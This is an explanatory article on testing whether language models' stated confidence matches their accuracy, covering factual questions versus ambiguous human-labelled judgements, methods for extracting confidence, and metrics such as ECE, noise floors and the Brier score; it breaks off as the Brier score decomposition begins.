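# Testing whether language models' confidence matches their accuracy, on human-reviewed language tasks and on factual questions

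## What calibration is, and the two classes of question it is tested on

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers users' questions. Its confidence is the probability it gives, in any form, that an answer is correct. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. People who act on a model's answers have to decide which to accept and which to check, and they will check too few if the model gives 95% confidence to answers that are right two times in three.

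### From rain forecasts to language models

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. A single dry day cannot refute a forecast of a 30% chance of rain, so forecasts have to be judged in groups. They are calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and so on. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, write the condition as p(x = 1 | f) = f for every forecast value f, where x = 1 means that rain or snow fell. They compared almost 13 million forecasts from the US National Weather Service and two private companies with the records of 734 weather stations. In the cool half of the year, the Service's day-ahead forecasts averaged 20.1%, and precipitation followed 21.8% of the time. Some of that gap may arise because the Service seldom displays a forecast of 10% and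 the study counted every blank as zero. Similar averages are not enough to show calibration, because forecasts that are too high at some values of f and too low at others can cancel out.

The Service attached rain probabilities to its public forecasts nationwide from 1965, and Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported that forecasters could give such figures reliably. Forty years later Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the neural networks of the day were more accurate than those of a decade earlier and worse calibrated, with confidence running well ahead of accuracy. Their definition is the one that researchers now widely apply to language models:

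$$\mathbb{P}\left(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p\right) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Here Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the correct answer and P̂ the model's confidence. The formula means that among the questions on which the model's confidence is p, the share it answers correctly is p. Nobody can check this exactly, because p can take infinitely many values and a test has a limited number of answers. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidence and average the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy, which gives the expected calibration error (ECE). The formula also requires a known correct answer, and for many language tasks most of the difficulty is in determining what that answer is.

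### Why an accurate model need not be calibrated, nor a calibrated one useful

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 600 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 60%. The model is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches the share of answers that are right, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 400 wrong answers. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use this case to argue that calibration cannot be the only test of a confidence figure. A weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day has the same problem.

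Such a model lacks error ranking, which is how well confidence places wrong answers below right ones, regardless of the exact numbers. A model can also rank answers well without being calibrated. If it gives 40% to every right answer and 30% to every wrong one, it ranks them perfectly, but all of its answers at 40% are right and all of its answers at 30% are wrong. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses two similar toy cases to show that neither property implies the other.

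Accuracy is also separate from calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a percentage confidence in each answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, but it tied with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the Brier score, at 0.103. This score is the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The tie is only weak evidence that accuracy and calibration are separate. The human volunteer who took the same test got only 70.5% of the answers right but had a Brier score of 0.105, which is stronger evidence, although it comes from one person.

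Another problem is that the Brier score mixes calibration with error ranking. The model that always gives 60% is perfectly calibrated, yet it would score 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. That is worse than 0.1875, the baseline ffrench-Constant and colleagues set for guessing blindly among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. Five of the 15 models did worse than this baseline, and the score alone does not show whether poor calibration or poor error ranking was the cause.

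A model's calibration also depends on which questions it is tested on. Matta and colleagues point out that if one keeps only the questions a model got wrong, any confidence above zero is too high, even if the model looked well calibrated on the full set. More ordinary selections have the same effect. A model that gives 70% confidence to every answer, and is right on 90% of questions about dates and 50% of judgements about sentences, is calibrated on an even mix of the two but not on either alone.

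### What "correct" means for a date and for a sentence

A factual lookup is a question with one fixed answer that can be checked against a record. One example is "In which year was the municipality of Motavita, Boyacá, Colombia, founded?" The reference answer, which is used to score the model, is 1816. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists this question among many similar ones from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues built at OpenAI (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). An answer is correct if it matches the record. One paid trainer wrote each question and answer and linked a supporting web page, and a second trainer answered the question independently. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers agreed. The trainers' opinions don't determine which answer is correct, so if both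 had the year wrong, a better source could show it.

A language judgement task is different because its right answer depends on how people read a text or apply a rule to it. In one common form, natural language inference, a reviewer (a person who labels an item, or checks a label or a model's answer) reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and marks whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In one item, the premise describes a woman in a tan top and jeans who "is sitting on a bench wearing headphones", and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music."

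The woman's headphones suggest music, but she could be listening to a lecture or to nothing. Three of the five people who originally labelled the item chose "implied" and two chose "neither", so the majority label, the single answer most reviewers chose, was "implied". Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, then gave the item to 100 new reviewers and told them to choose "implied" only for statements that are *definitely* correct. Ninety-three chose "neither" and seven chose "implied". A model that had answered "implied" with 90% confidence would have been right by the old label and wrong by the new one. No archive can settle which answer is right, because the standard is the judgment of a group of readers following an instruction, and a different group or instruction may give a different answer.

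Weather forecasters face a mild form of this problem, because the observations they use as "truth" also contain errors. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research notes this in its guide *Forecast Verification*, and says forecasters can mostly ignore these errors as long as they are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts. That reasoning holds fairly well for founding dates but poorly for the headphones item, where the reference answer itself flipped. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, trace the difficulty to the usual definition of calibration, which assumes that every answer is either right or wrong.

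### Model ignorance and item ambiguity

Model ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty that more knowledge or skill would remove. A model that splits its confidence between 1780, 1816 and 1840 for Motavita has this kind of uncertainty, and a page of municipal history would resolve it. ConfidenceBench includes even purer cases, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. That question is clear and has a definite answer, but the model has no way to find it.

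Item ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty, is uncertainty that remains for any reader given the same text. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the textbook example of a fair coin, where no amount of extra data will move the forecast for heads away from 50%. A sentence pair from Nie and colleagues is much like this. The premise describes a person gliding at sunrise under a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". The 100 reviewers split evenly between "implied" and "neither". It is unclear whether gliding is a kind of falling and whether "to safety" requires a danger to escape from. A better-read reader would have the same doubt. Asking the parachutist would add information to the text and so make a new item.

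By this standard, the headphones item is only slightly ambiguous. If a model divides its confidence evenly between "implied" and "neither", its uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance of how strictly people take the word "definitely".

A confidence figure alone does not show which kind of uncertainty produced it. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, observe that some researchers read a model's probabilities as confidence that its answer is right, while others read them as a prediction of how many people would choose each answer. They connect the first reading with the model's ignorance and the second with the item's ambiguity. So if a model spreads its probability evenly over the options, every option may be defensible, or the prediction may be unreliable. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that a model may have the knowledge a question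 calls for and still vary its answers because the question allows several.

High confidence can also mislead, because it is poor evidence that the question was clear. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often settle on one arbitrary reading of an ambiguous question and answer it with apparent confidence. Their uncertainty was lower on these questions than on questions they answered wrongly.

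### Two ends of a range

Both factual questions and language judgements can involve a mix of ignorance and ambiguity. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty even after their checks. One faulty question asks for the year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition, but it appeared in both 2014 and 2015, so the question has two right answers.

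SimpleQA's question writers had to avoid ambiguous questions, but *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) found that over half of the Google queries it sampled were ambiguous. For example, someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out could mean the London premiere on 4 November 2001 or the general release on 16 November. Annotators often noticed the ambiguity only after reading through Wikipedia, so a question can seem to have one clear answer to both the person who writes it and the person who checks it.

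Many language judgements, however, are clear. *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gives "Is 'learn' a verb?" and the capital of Italy as questions on which people agree well enough for a single right answer to make sense, and contrasts them with whether a comment is toxic. The headphones and parachute items show what can go wrong, but they overstate how often it does, because they come from a part of the data that Nie and colleagues picked because only three of the five original reviewers had agreed. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues also collected 50 new labels for each of 100 sentence pairs on which all five had agreed. The average entropy of the labels (a measure of spread, zero when everyone chooses the same answer) was 0.31 for those pairs, against 0.80 for the contested ones.

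### Three things "human-reviewed uncertainty" can mean

Human-reviewed uncertainty is a record people make of how doubtful an item's answer is. The phrase covers three practices, which yield different information.

In the simplest case, a person checked the label, as in SimpleQA. The check removes bad questions but doesn't measure how doubtful each remaining question is. The 3% error estimate applies to the whole set and gives no particular reason to suspect the Motavita answer.

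Alternatively, the data set's builders keep the disagreement among several reviewers. For the headphones item this gives a label distribution, the share of reviewers who chose each answer: 93% "neither", 7% "implied", 0% "contradicted". A label distribution holds much more information than a single label, but it still contains noise. Plank distinguishes genuine variation, where more than one answer is plausible, from errors such as lapses of attention. The seven reviewers who chose "implied" could include cases of both.

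People can also give the probabilities themselves. In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) had workers rate on a slider how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise, and averaged two or three responses per pair. Two pairs labelled "neither" shared the premise "A man is singing into a microphone", but workers put the chance that a man performs a song at 95% and the chance that he is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium at 0.6%.

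The share of reviewers who mark a hypothesis as implied can differ greatly from the probability they would give that it is true. Only 7% marked the music hypothesis as implied. Reviewers chose "neither" because the premise does not make it certain that the woman is listening to music, but the same people might well have put the chance at 80% if they had been given a slider. Chen and colleagues' workers put the chance that a couple walking on a beach are holding hands at about 81%, and that pair is also labelled "neither". A tester who compares a model's probability for the event with the share of reviewers who chose the label will find a large error where there may be none.

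### The steps of a calibration test

For either class of question, a test runs in this order:

1. **Obtain a confidence figure.** The model answers "1816", or "neither", and the tester gets from it a probability that this is correct.
2. **Obtain a reference answer.** For Motavita this is the year in the record. For the headphones item it is the majority label or the whole 93-to-7 spread, and the tester has to choose.
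3. **Compare.** One answer at 70% proves nothing, right or wrong, so the tester pools many answers with similar confidence and sets that confidence against the share that were right.
4. **Interpret.** A gap may come from the model, but also from faulty or disputed reference answers, or from the selection of questions.
5. **Correct.** If the gap is real and steady, the tester can adjust the model's figures afterwards with the help of labelled examples, which is called recalibration.

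## How a confidence figure is obtained from a language model

A chat model asked when Motavita was founded answers with a sentence. A calibration test also requires a probability for that answer, which testers can get in six main ways. These methods can give quite different figures for the same answer from the same model because each measures something slightly different.

### The probability of the answer's tokens

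A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. A tester who can see these figures gets a measure of confidence almost for free, but commercial services usually hide them, as Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*

Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string. Long answers score low on this measure simply because they are long, so testers often correct for length. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use this formula:

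$$s(R) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i=1}^{|R|} \log p(r_i \mid r_{<i}, X)\right)$$

Here X is the question, R is the answer, |R| is the number of tokens in it, and p is the model's probability for token rᵢ, given the question and the tokens before it. The result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a string probability of 0.36 and a length-normalised probability of 0.71.

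Correcting for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities can hide a low probability on the token that matters. Suppose the model writes "The town was founded in 1816." and gives the year a probability of 0.4 and each of the other six tokens (five words and a full stop) 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.87, more than twice the probability of the year. Asking for only the year avoids this problem.

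A model's probability for a single answer is also split among different wordings of it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Both are right, but they are different strings, so each gets only part of the answer's total probability. To avoid this, they listed lettered options in the prompt and read the probability of each letter. In this format, their largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. However, replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. Choosing among listed options only requires comparing them, which is easier than judging whether any of them is right.

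Lettered options suit language judgements because the tester has already fixed the labels. For the headphones item, the tester shows the model "implied", "neither" and "contradicted" as A, B and C, and reads off the three probabilities. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, had models classify news and found that predictions with more concentrated token probabilities were systematically more accurate. This suggests that the probabilities can help rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong, but they could still all be too high or too low. Tahir (2026), in *Build your own decision model*, warns that without extra training, a letter's probability probably reflects how sure the model is about the next token rather than the chance that the answer is correct. For example, a model that tends to pick A would give A a higher probability whatever the right answer was, and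 the tester would read this as confidence.

### A number the model writes

The tester can ask the model, "In which year was Motavita founded? Give your answer and the probability that it is correct." The model writes "1816, 70%". This method takes one call and works with any model that writes text.

When a model writes "70%" as its confidence, that figure is generated text like the rest of its answer. Hume (2026) points out in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* that a model's probability of writing "90% confident" does not establish a 90% chance of being right. No other method guarantees accurate confidence figures either, but a test can show whether the written figures match the results.

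*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early test, found that written numbers were generally better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. It studied five chat models that their makers had tuned on human ratings of answers. On trivia questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) was 0.140 with the model's own probabilities and 0.068 with written ones. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.078 and 0.024. Written numbers did worse in some cases, such as on school science questions, where Claude 1 had an ECE of 0.216 with its own probabilities and 0.265 with written ones.

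Chat tuning is a likely reason for the gap. It rewards a model for giving the answer people prefer, which tends to concentrate probability on that answer whether or not there are good grounds for it. Kadavath and colleagues saw this in their own chat-tuned models, whose probabilities looked badly calibrated until the researchers made them less extreme.

Tian and colleagues compared models' written confidence numbers with agreement among repeated answers. Many of the models were closed, so instead of reading token probabilities, they asked each question ten times and used the share of the most common answer as an estimate. People often cite the study as showing that written numbers beat token probabilities, but it did not test that directly.

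Small changes to the prompt affected calibration about as much as the choice of method. ChatGPT's expected calibration error (ECE) on the science questions fell from 0.234 to 0.065 when it had to give four guesses with a probability for each. On trivia, its ECE rose from 0.068 to 0.131 when it had to give one guess and then the probability in a second message. Letting it reason before answering did not improve calibration.

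On a language judgement, the written number has one advantage over the other methods because the tester can specify which quantity the model should estimate. A good model could reasonably give different answers, such as 95% and 80%, to "How likely is it that 'neither' is the correct label?" and "What share of 100 readers would choose 'neither'?" The question "How confident are you?" alone doesn't specify which of these the model should estimate.

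### Hedging words turned into numbers

People seldom ask a language model for a percentage, and it is more likely to answer with something like "I think it was 1816". To test whether the confidence in such answers matches the model's accuracy, someone has to decide what probability "I think" stands for.

Tian and colleagues had models choose from a fixed list of phrases running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and converted each phrase to a probability using a survey of 123 people. They also tried replacing each survey value with the model's accuracy on separate questions when it used that phrase. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, this cut ChatGPT's ECE from 0.306 to 0.125. But a reader who doesn't know the model's accuracy for a phrase will take the phrase at its usual meaning, so the survey values are the fairer test of whether the model's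 wording misleads people.

Because a fixed list covers few of the ways models hedge, Tao and colleagues built a larger collection. They had four models (GPT-5, Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer 200 SimpleQA questions at five levels of confidence, and took 10,000 of the resulting expressions. Five paid workers rated each expression from 0 to 100. The researchers then identified the workers who had reliably followed instructions, and kept only ratings within one standard deviation of those workers' average for that confidence level. This left about a quarter of the 50,000 ratings. The final test set contains the 1,622 expressions that still had at least three ratings, 988 of them from the "moderate" level.

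Tao and colleagues used these ratings to train a small model to convert hedged sentences into numbers. Its mean squared error was 51, compared with 183 for GPT-5 prompted to do the same task, so its typical error was about 7 points on the 100-point scale rather than about 14. The filter probably makes both errors look smaller than they are, because it removes not only careless ratings but also those of people who sincerely read "I believe" as 50 when most read it as 75. Yeh and colleagues instead keep such disagreement by representing each hedge as a spread of values, which is narrow if readers agree on what it means and wide if they do not.

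Knowing how people read hedges does not show whether a model uses them consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) defined each hedging phrase by a model's average confidence when using it, for 13 models on 11 datasets. They measured confidence in a sentence by how rarely the model's other attempts at the question contradicted it. They then tested how well each average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same phrase. GPT-5's averages were off by 0.11 on the task they came from and by 0.26 on other tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's were off by 0.08 and 0.12.

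For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between tasks in the order of the phrases was only 0.27 when Liu and Cohan compared actual hedges. It was 0.88 when they also counted "no hedge at all" as a phrase. The model therefore distinguished hedging from not hedging fairly reliably, but distinguished one hedge from another much less reliably. A conversion table based on trivia may be wrong for complaints.

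Language judgements add another difficulty, because a hedge can be part of the answer's content. If a model writes "She is probably listening to music" about the woman with headphones, "probably" describes how likely the event is, and the model may have high confidence that the right label is "neither". Converting the sentence to 75% confidence in "implied" would be a mistake.

### Agreement among repeated samples

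Models normally pick each token partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. A tester can ask the question ten times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and count the answers in each group. If seven answers to the question about Motavita mean 1816, two mean 1780 and one means 1840, the tester takes the share of the largest group, 70%, as the model's confidence in 1816.

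The whole split can also be summarised by its entropy, which researchers call semantic entropy when the groups are groups of meanings:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Here p(c) is the share of samples in group c. (If token probabilities are available, testers can add up the probabilities of the answers in each group instead of counting.) For the split of 7, 2 and 1:

$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

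If all ten answers agreed, H would be 0. If all ten differed, it would be ln 10, or 2.30.

The confidence figure depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. Suppose the seven answers of 1816 came in four wordings, used three times, twice, once and once, and the two answers of 1780 were worded differently from each other. If only identical strings were grouped together, the ten samples would form seven groups, the largest would hold 30%, and the entropy would be 1.83, so the model would look far less sure of the year than it is. Researchers usually use another language model to judge which answers match. Tian and colleagues used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. It is easy to match "1816" with "in 1816", but harder to decide whether "1816" matches "the early nineteenth century".

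Entropy is not a probability, so it cannot be used directly in a calibration test. It can also rank answers differently from the largest share. If ten sampled answers split seven, two and one among three years, the entropy is 0.80 and the largest share is 70%. If they split evenly between two years, the entropy falls to 0.69, which indicates more certainty, even though the largest share has dropped to 50%.

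Ten samples also give only a rough figure. If the model's true rate of answering 1816 is 70%, the share of samples with that answer will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. Yeh and colleagues represent this uncertainty by recording seven matches and three misses as a distribution centred on 0.7. The distribution would be much narrower for 70 matches and 30 misses. Tian and colleagues tried 20 samples instead of ten with ChatGPT and found no meaningful improvement in calibration, so sampling noise was probably not the main source of error there.

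Scattered answers to a factual question usually mean that the model hasn't learned the fact, because a model that had learned the correct year, for example, would keep giving it. But consistent answers can still be wrong. A model that has learned a wrong date will repeat it ten times and get a confidence figure of 100%.

On a language judgement, the same scatter is harder to interpret. If ten samples on the headphones item split into seven "neither", two "implied" and one "contradicted", the entropy is again 0.80. The scatter may come from uncertainty about how strictly to take the instruction, or it may reflect a real division among readers. An extreme case is a question with many right answers, such as Kadavath and colleagues' example of naming a composite integer (a whole number that is not 1 and not prime) between 1 and 100. A model that can name all 74 could give ten different correct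 answers, and its agreement would be 10%. High agreement doesn't prove that an item is clear either. *Why Don't You Know?* found that models often settle on one reading of an ambiguous question.

### The model's probability that its own answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues proposed a method called P(True), in which the model evaluates its own answer. For example, the model may first answer a question with "George Washington was the first president." The tester then gives the model the question and this proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The tester takes the probability of the token for A as the model's confidence.

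Asking the model how likely an answer is to be true avoids the problem of one answer having several wordings, since "Washington" and the full sentence can both get a high probability. The question is also directly about correctness, whereas the token method only shows how likely the model was to write those words.

In the original experiments, P(True) worked poorly when the prompt contained only the question and the answer, with values close to 50% for typical answers. It worked much better when the prompt included 20 solved examples. Adding five of the model's own attempts at the question improved it further, and the calibration was then reasonable. The extra attempts helped more with short answers than with long ones such as computer programs. Models judged their own answers less well than answers people had written, perhaps because a model tends to produce answers that it also rates as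 plausible.

P(True) did less well in later tests. Tian and colleagues tried a version with ChatGPT that estimated the probability from samples. On all three of their question sets, it was worse calibrated than the share of sampled answers that matched the most common one. Tao and colleagues tested P(True) on SimpleQA with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and found that a right answer had a higher value than a wrong one 49% of the time, which is no better than chance.

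With P(True), the tester asks about each label separately, so the values need not add up to 100%. For the parachute item, on which 100 reviewers split evenly, a model could give 90% to "implied" and 90% to "neither". Both figures are sensible if the model treats "true" as "defensible", but they cannot both be right if only one label can count as correct.

### Option probabilities from a decision model

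A decision model returns a probability for each answer the user allows and writes no text. TypeSafe released the first prominent one, Jev, in September 2026. Others soon followed, and *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) lists products from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI. OpenAI's product offers the same three question types as Jev, according to *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026).

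The user sends Jev a text and one or more questions about it. A "choice" question lists options, a "score" question lists ordered levels, and a yes/no question (which TypeSafe calls "noul", from Bernoulli) states something that may be true. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) records that Jev sorted a complaint about a failed payout into "billing" with a probability of 0.97. In another recorded answer, about how to handle a coding agent's command that could overwrite other people's work, Jev gave 0.50 to asking the user and 0.49 to blocking the command.

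How Jev produces these figures is only partly public. Hume sent it about 10,000 requests and studied how response times changed with the input. From the results and TypeSafe's documents, Hume infers that Jev reads the text and the options like an ordinary language model, then turns its internal state directly into probabilities instead of writing an answer. Hume calls this account speculative. Tahir shows that a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, can imitate the outward behaviour if every token except the option letters is blocked. TypeSafe claims that Jev differs in its training. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, calls the method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" and describes the resulting probabilities as calibrated. Such training does not guarantee calibration on every task. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*,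 found that only 44% of the answers Jev gave with a confidence of 0.6 to 0.7 were right.

A tester also has to pick the right number from the response. For choice and score questions, TypeSafe's *Introduction* lists a field named "confidence" alongside the probabilities. An unofficial Japanese guide, *Jev 図解ガイド*, reprints a sample in which a support request gets 0.840 for "technical", 0.159 for "billing" and 0.001 for "sales", with a "confidence" of 0.596. Dividing the entropy of those three probabilities by its maximum, ln 3, and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.594, so the field seems to measure how concentrated the probabilities are. The figure to compare with accuracy is 0.840, and a tester who used 0.596 would probably conclude that Jev's confidence is far too low. Yes/no questions return a single number, the probability of "yes", so 0.07 means 93% confidence in "no".

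Decision models work well for language judgements because the labels are known in advance, but less well for factual lookups. Jev can give a probability for 1816 only if the user lists that year as an option, so the question tests recognition rather than recall. The probabilities for a choice question must also add up to 1, and they would do so even if every listed year were wrong. Jevals recommends adding an "other" option for this reason, but Kadavath and colleagues had trouble with "none of the above", which suggests checking that the model uses "other". Jev also gives no reasons for its answers. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, observes that if Jev marks a message as spam, the user cannot see which part of the message was responsible.

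### How the method changes the verdict

Tao and colleagues applied several of these methods to the same models. The table gives the ECE (lower is better) for two of them on SimpleQA and on NQ-Open, an easier set of questions drawn from Google searches. "Unprompted hedges" are those the models used when given only the question, and "prompted hedges" are those they used when also told to hedge if unsure.

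| Method | GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA | GPT-5 mini, NQ-Open | gpt-oss-120b, SimpleQA | gpt-oss-120b, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted hedges | 0.484 | 0.254 | 0.663 | 0.269 |
| Prompted hedges | 0.342 | 0.211 | 0.630 | 0.236 |
| Written number | 0.289 | 0.322 | 0.557 | 0.312 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.345 | 0.214 |
| P(True) | not tested | not tested | 0.578 | 0.351 |
| Token probability | not tested | not tested | 0.691 | 0.339 |

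For both GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-120b, written numbers were better calibrated than prompted hedges on SimpleQA but worse on NQ-Open. The method also affects which questions GPT-5 mini seems to handle better. Its written numbers were slightly better calibrated on SimpleQA than on NQ-Open, but its hedges were much better calibrated on NQ-Open. The ranking of the two models on NQ-Open also depends on the method. With written numbers, gpt-oss-120b is marginally better calibrated, while with prompted hedges or agreement, GPT-5 mini is better.

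Agreement among samples had the lowest ECE in every column, whereas Tian and colleagues mostly found the reverse when they compared it with written numbers in 2023. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different models, questions and sampling details. But their results make it unsafe to assume that a rule such as "just ask for a number" will hold from one generation of models to the next. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's written numbers were better than agreement at error ranking. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 81% of the time with written numbers, compared with 73% with agreement.

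Part of the difference between methods may arise because they are scored on somewhat different sets of answers, even when the questions are identical. A prompt that asks for hedges can change the model's answer or lead it to refuse, and Tao and colleagues left refusals out of the ECE.

A statement like "GPT-5 mini has an ECE of 0.29" means little unless the tester also reports that the confidence was a written number and gives the prompt. Confidence based on hedges needs the table used to convert them to numbers, and confidence based on agreement between repeated answers needs the number of samples, the rule for grouping them and the sampling settings. Tian and colleagues, for instance, used each provider's default settings, and Claude's default excluded the least likely tokens at every step. This makes repeated answers more alike, which raises the measured confidence even though the model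 is the same.

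## How confidence is compared with results

Suppose a tester has a model's answers to 100 questions, a confidence figure for each answer, and a mark of right or wrong from the reference answers. The model used only three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | +0.10 |
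| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0 |

The model looks overconfident, since its average confidence is 0.79 and it got 73 answers right. The standard measures start from data like these and treat each answer as either right or wrong, so items on which reviewers disagree need other measures.

### The reliability diagram and the ECE

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident model's lie below it, and an underconfident model's lie above it. Here the points for 0.95 and 0.75 fall below the diagonal and the point for 0.55 falls on it. In *Smooth ECE*, Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) trace these diagrams to reliability tables that meteorologists were compiling by 1920.

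To compute the ECE, the tester sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins (often ten of equal width), and weights each bin's gap by the number of answers in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. For the 100 answers:

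$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.06$$

ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so it does not show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. If 34 of the 40 answers at 0.75 had been right instead of 26, the ECE would still be 0.06, but the model would be underconfident at that level and overconfident at another. The diagram would show this difference.

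### The noise floor

Even a perfectly calibrated model would not have an ECE of zero on this test. If each answer at 0.75 confidence has a 75% chance of being right, then 30 out of 40 such answers will be right on average, but 27 or 33 would not be unusual. Either result adds to the ECE, and because the gaps are absolute, a bin with more right answers than expected cannot offset a bin with fewer. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) points out that this upward bias grows as the model gets closer to perfect calibration.

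The noise floor is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance on the same test. A tester can find it by simulation:

1. Keep the model's 100 confidence figures as they are.
2. For each answer, draw a new result at random, with the probability of "right" equal to the stated confidence.
3. Compute the ECE from the new results.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times and take the average.

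On the 100 answers, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.05 and would score 0.06 or more about 38% of the time, so the model's 0.06 is weak evidence of miscalibration. An ECE of 0.10 or more would be stronger evidence, because a perfectly calibrated model would score that high only about 4% of the time. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, the model's ECE would still be 0.06, but the average for a perfectly calibrated model would drop to about 0.016, and the evidence would be strong.

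An ECE near the floor doesn't prove that a model is calibrated. The model's true accuracy at the three levels may well be 90%, 65% and 55%. In that case the model is overconfident, but 100 answers are too few to show it.

*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports the ECE of decision models as a multiple of the noise floor, which is estimated from 200 simulated sets of results. For a perfectly calibrated model, this ratio averages 1 but can reach about 1.5 by chance. In the 100-answer example, it is 1.2. On tests of 500 questions, the floor ranged from 0.002, when a model put nearly all its probability on one answer to each question, to 0.049, when it spread its probability widely. An ECE of 0.03 would be fifteen times the lowest floor but below the highest.

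A stricter version compares a model's ECE with a limit that a calibrated model would exceed only 5% of the time. Khan and Misri (2026) applied it to Laya, an open decision model, in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*. On 681 questions with three to five options, Laya's ECE was 0.054, just above the limit of 0.052. On 25 yes/no questions, its ECE was much higher, at 0.154, but below the limit of 0.195, so the result could easily be due to chance. A language model wrote and labelled these questions, so an answer counted as right if it matched that model's label.

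The same simulation can add a band to the reliability diagram. At each point, the band in *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of 1,000 simulated sets. In the 100-answer example, the band runs from 25 to 34 right answers at a confidence of 0.75 and from 36 to 40 at 0.95. The actual counts, 26 and 36, are both just inside it.

### The Brier score and its split

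The Brier score needs no bins:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score for the 100 answers is 0.1815. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three terms, one of which measures calibration alone:

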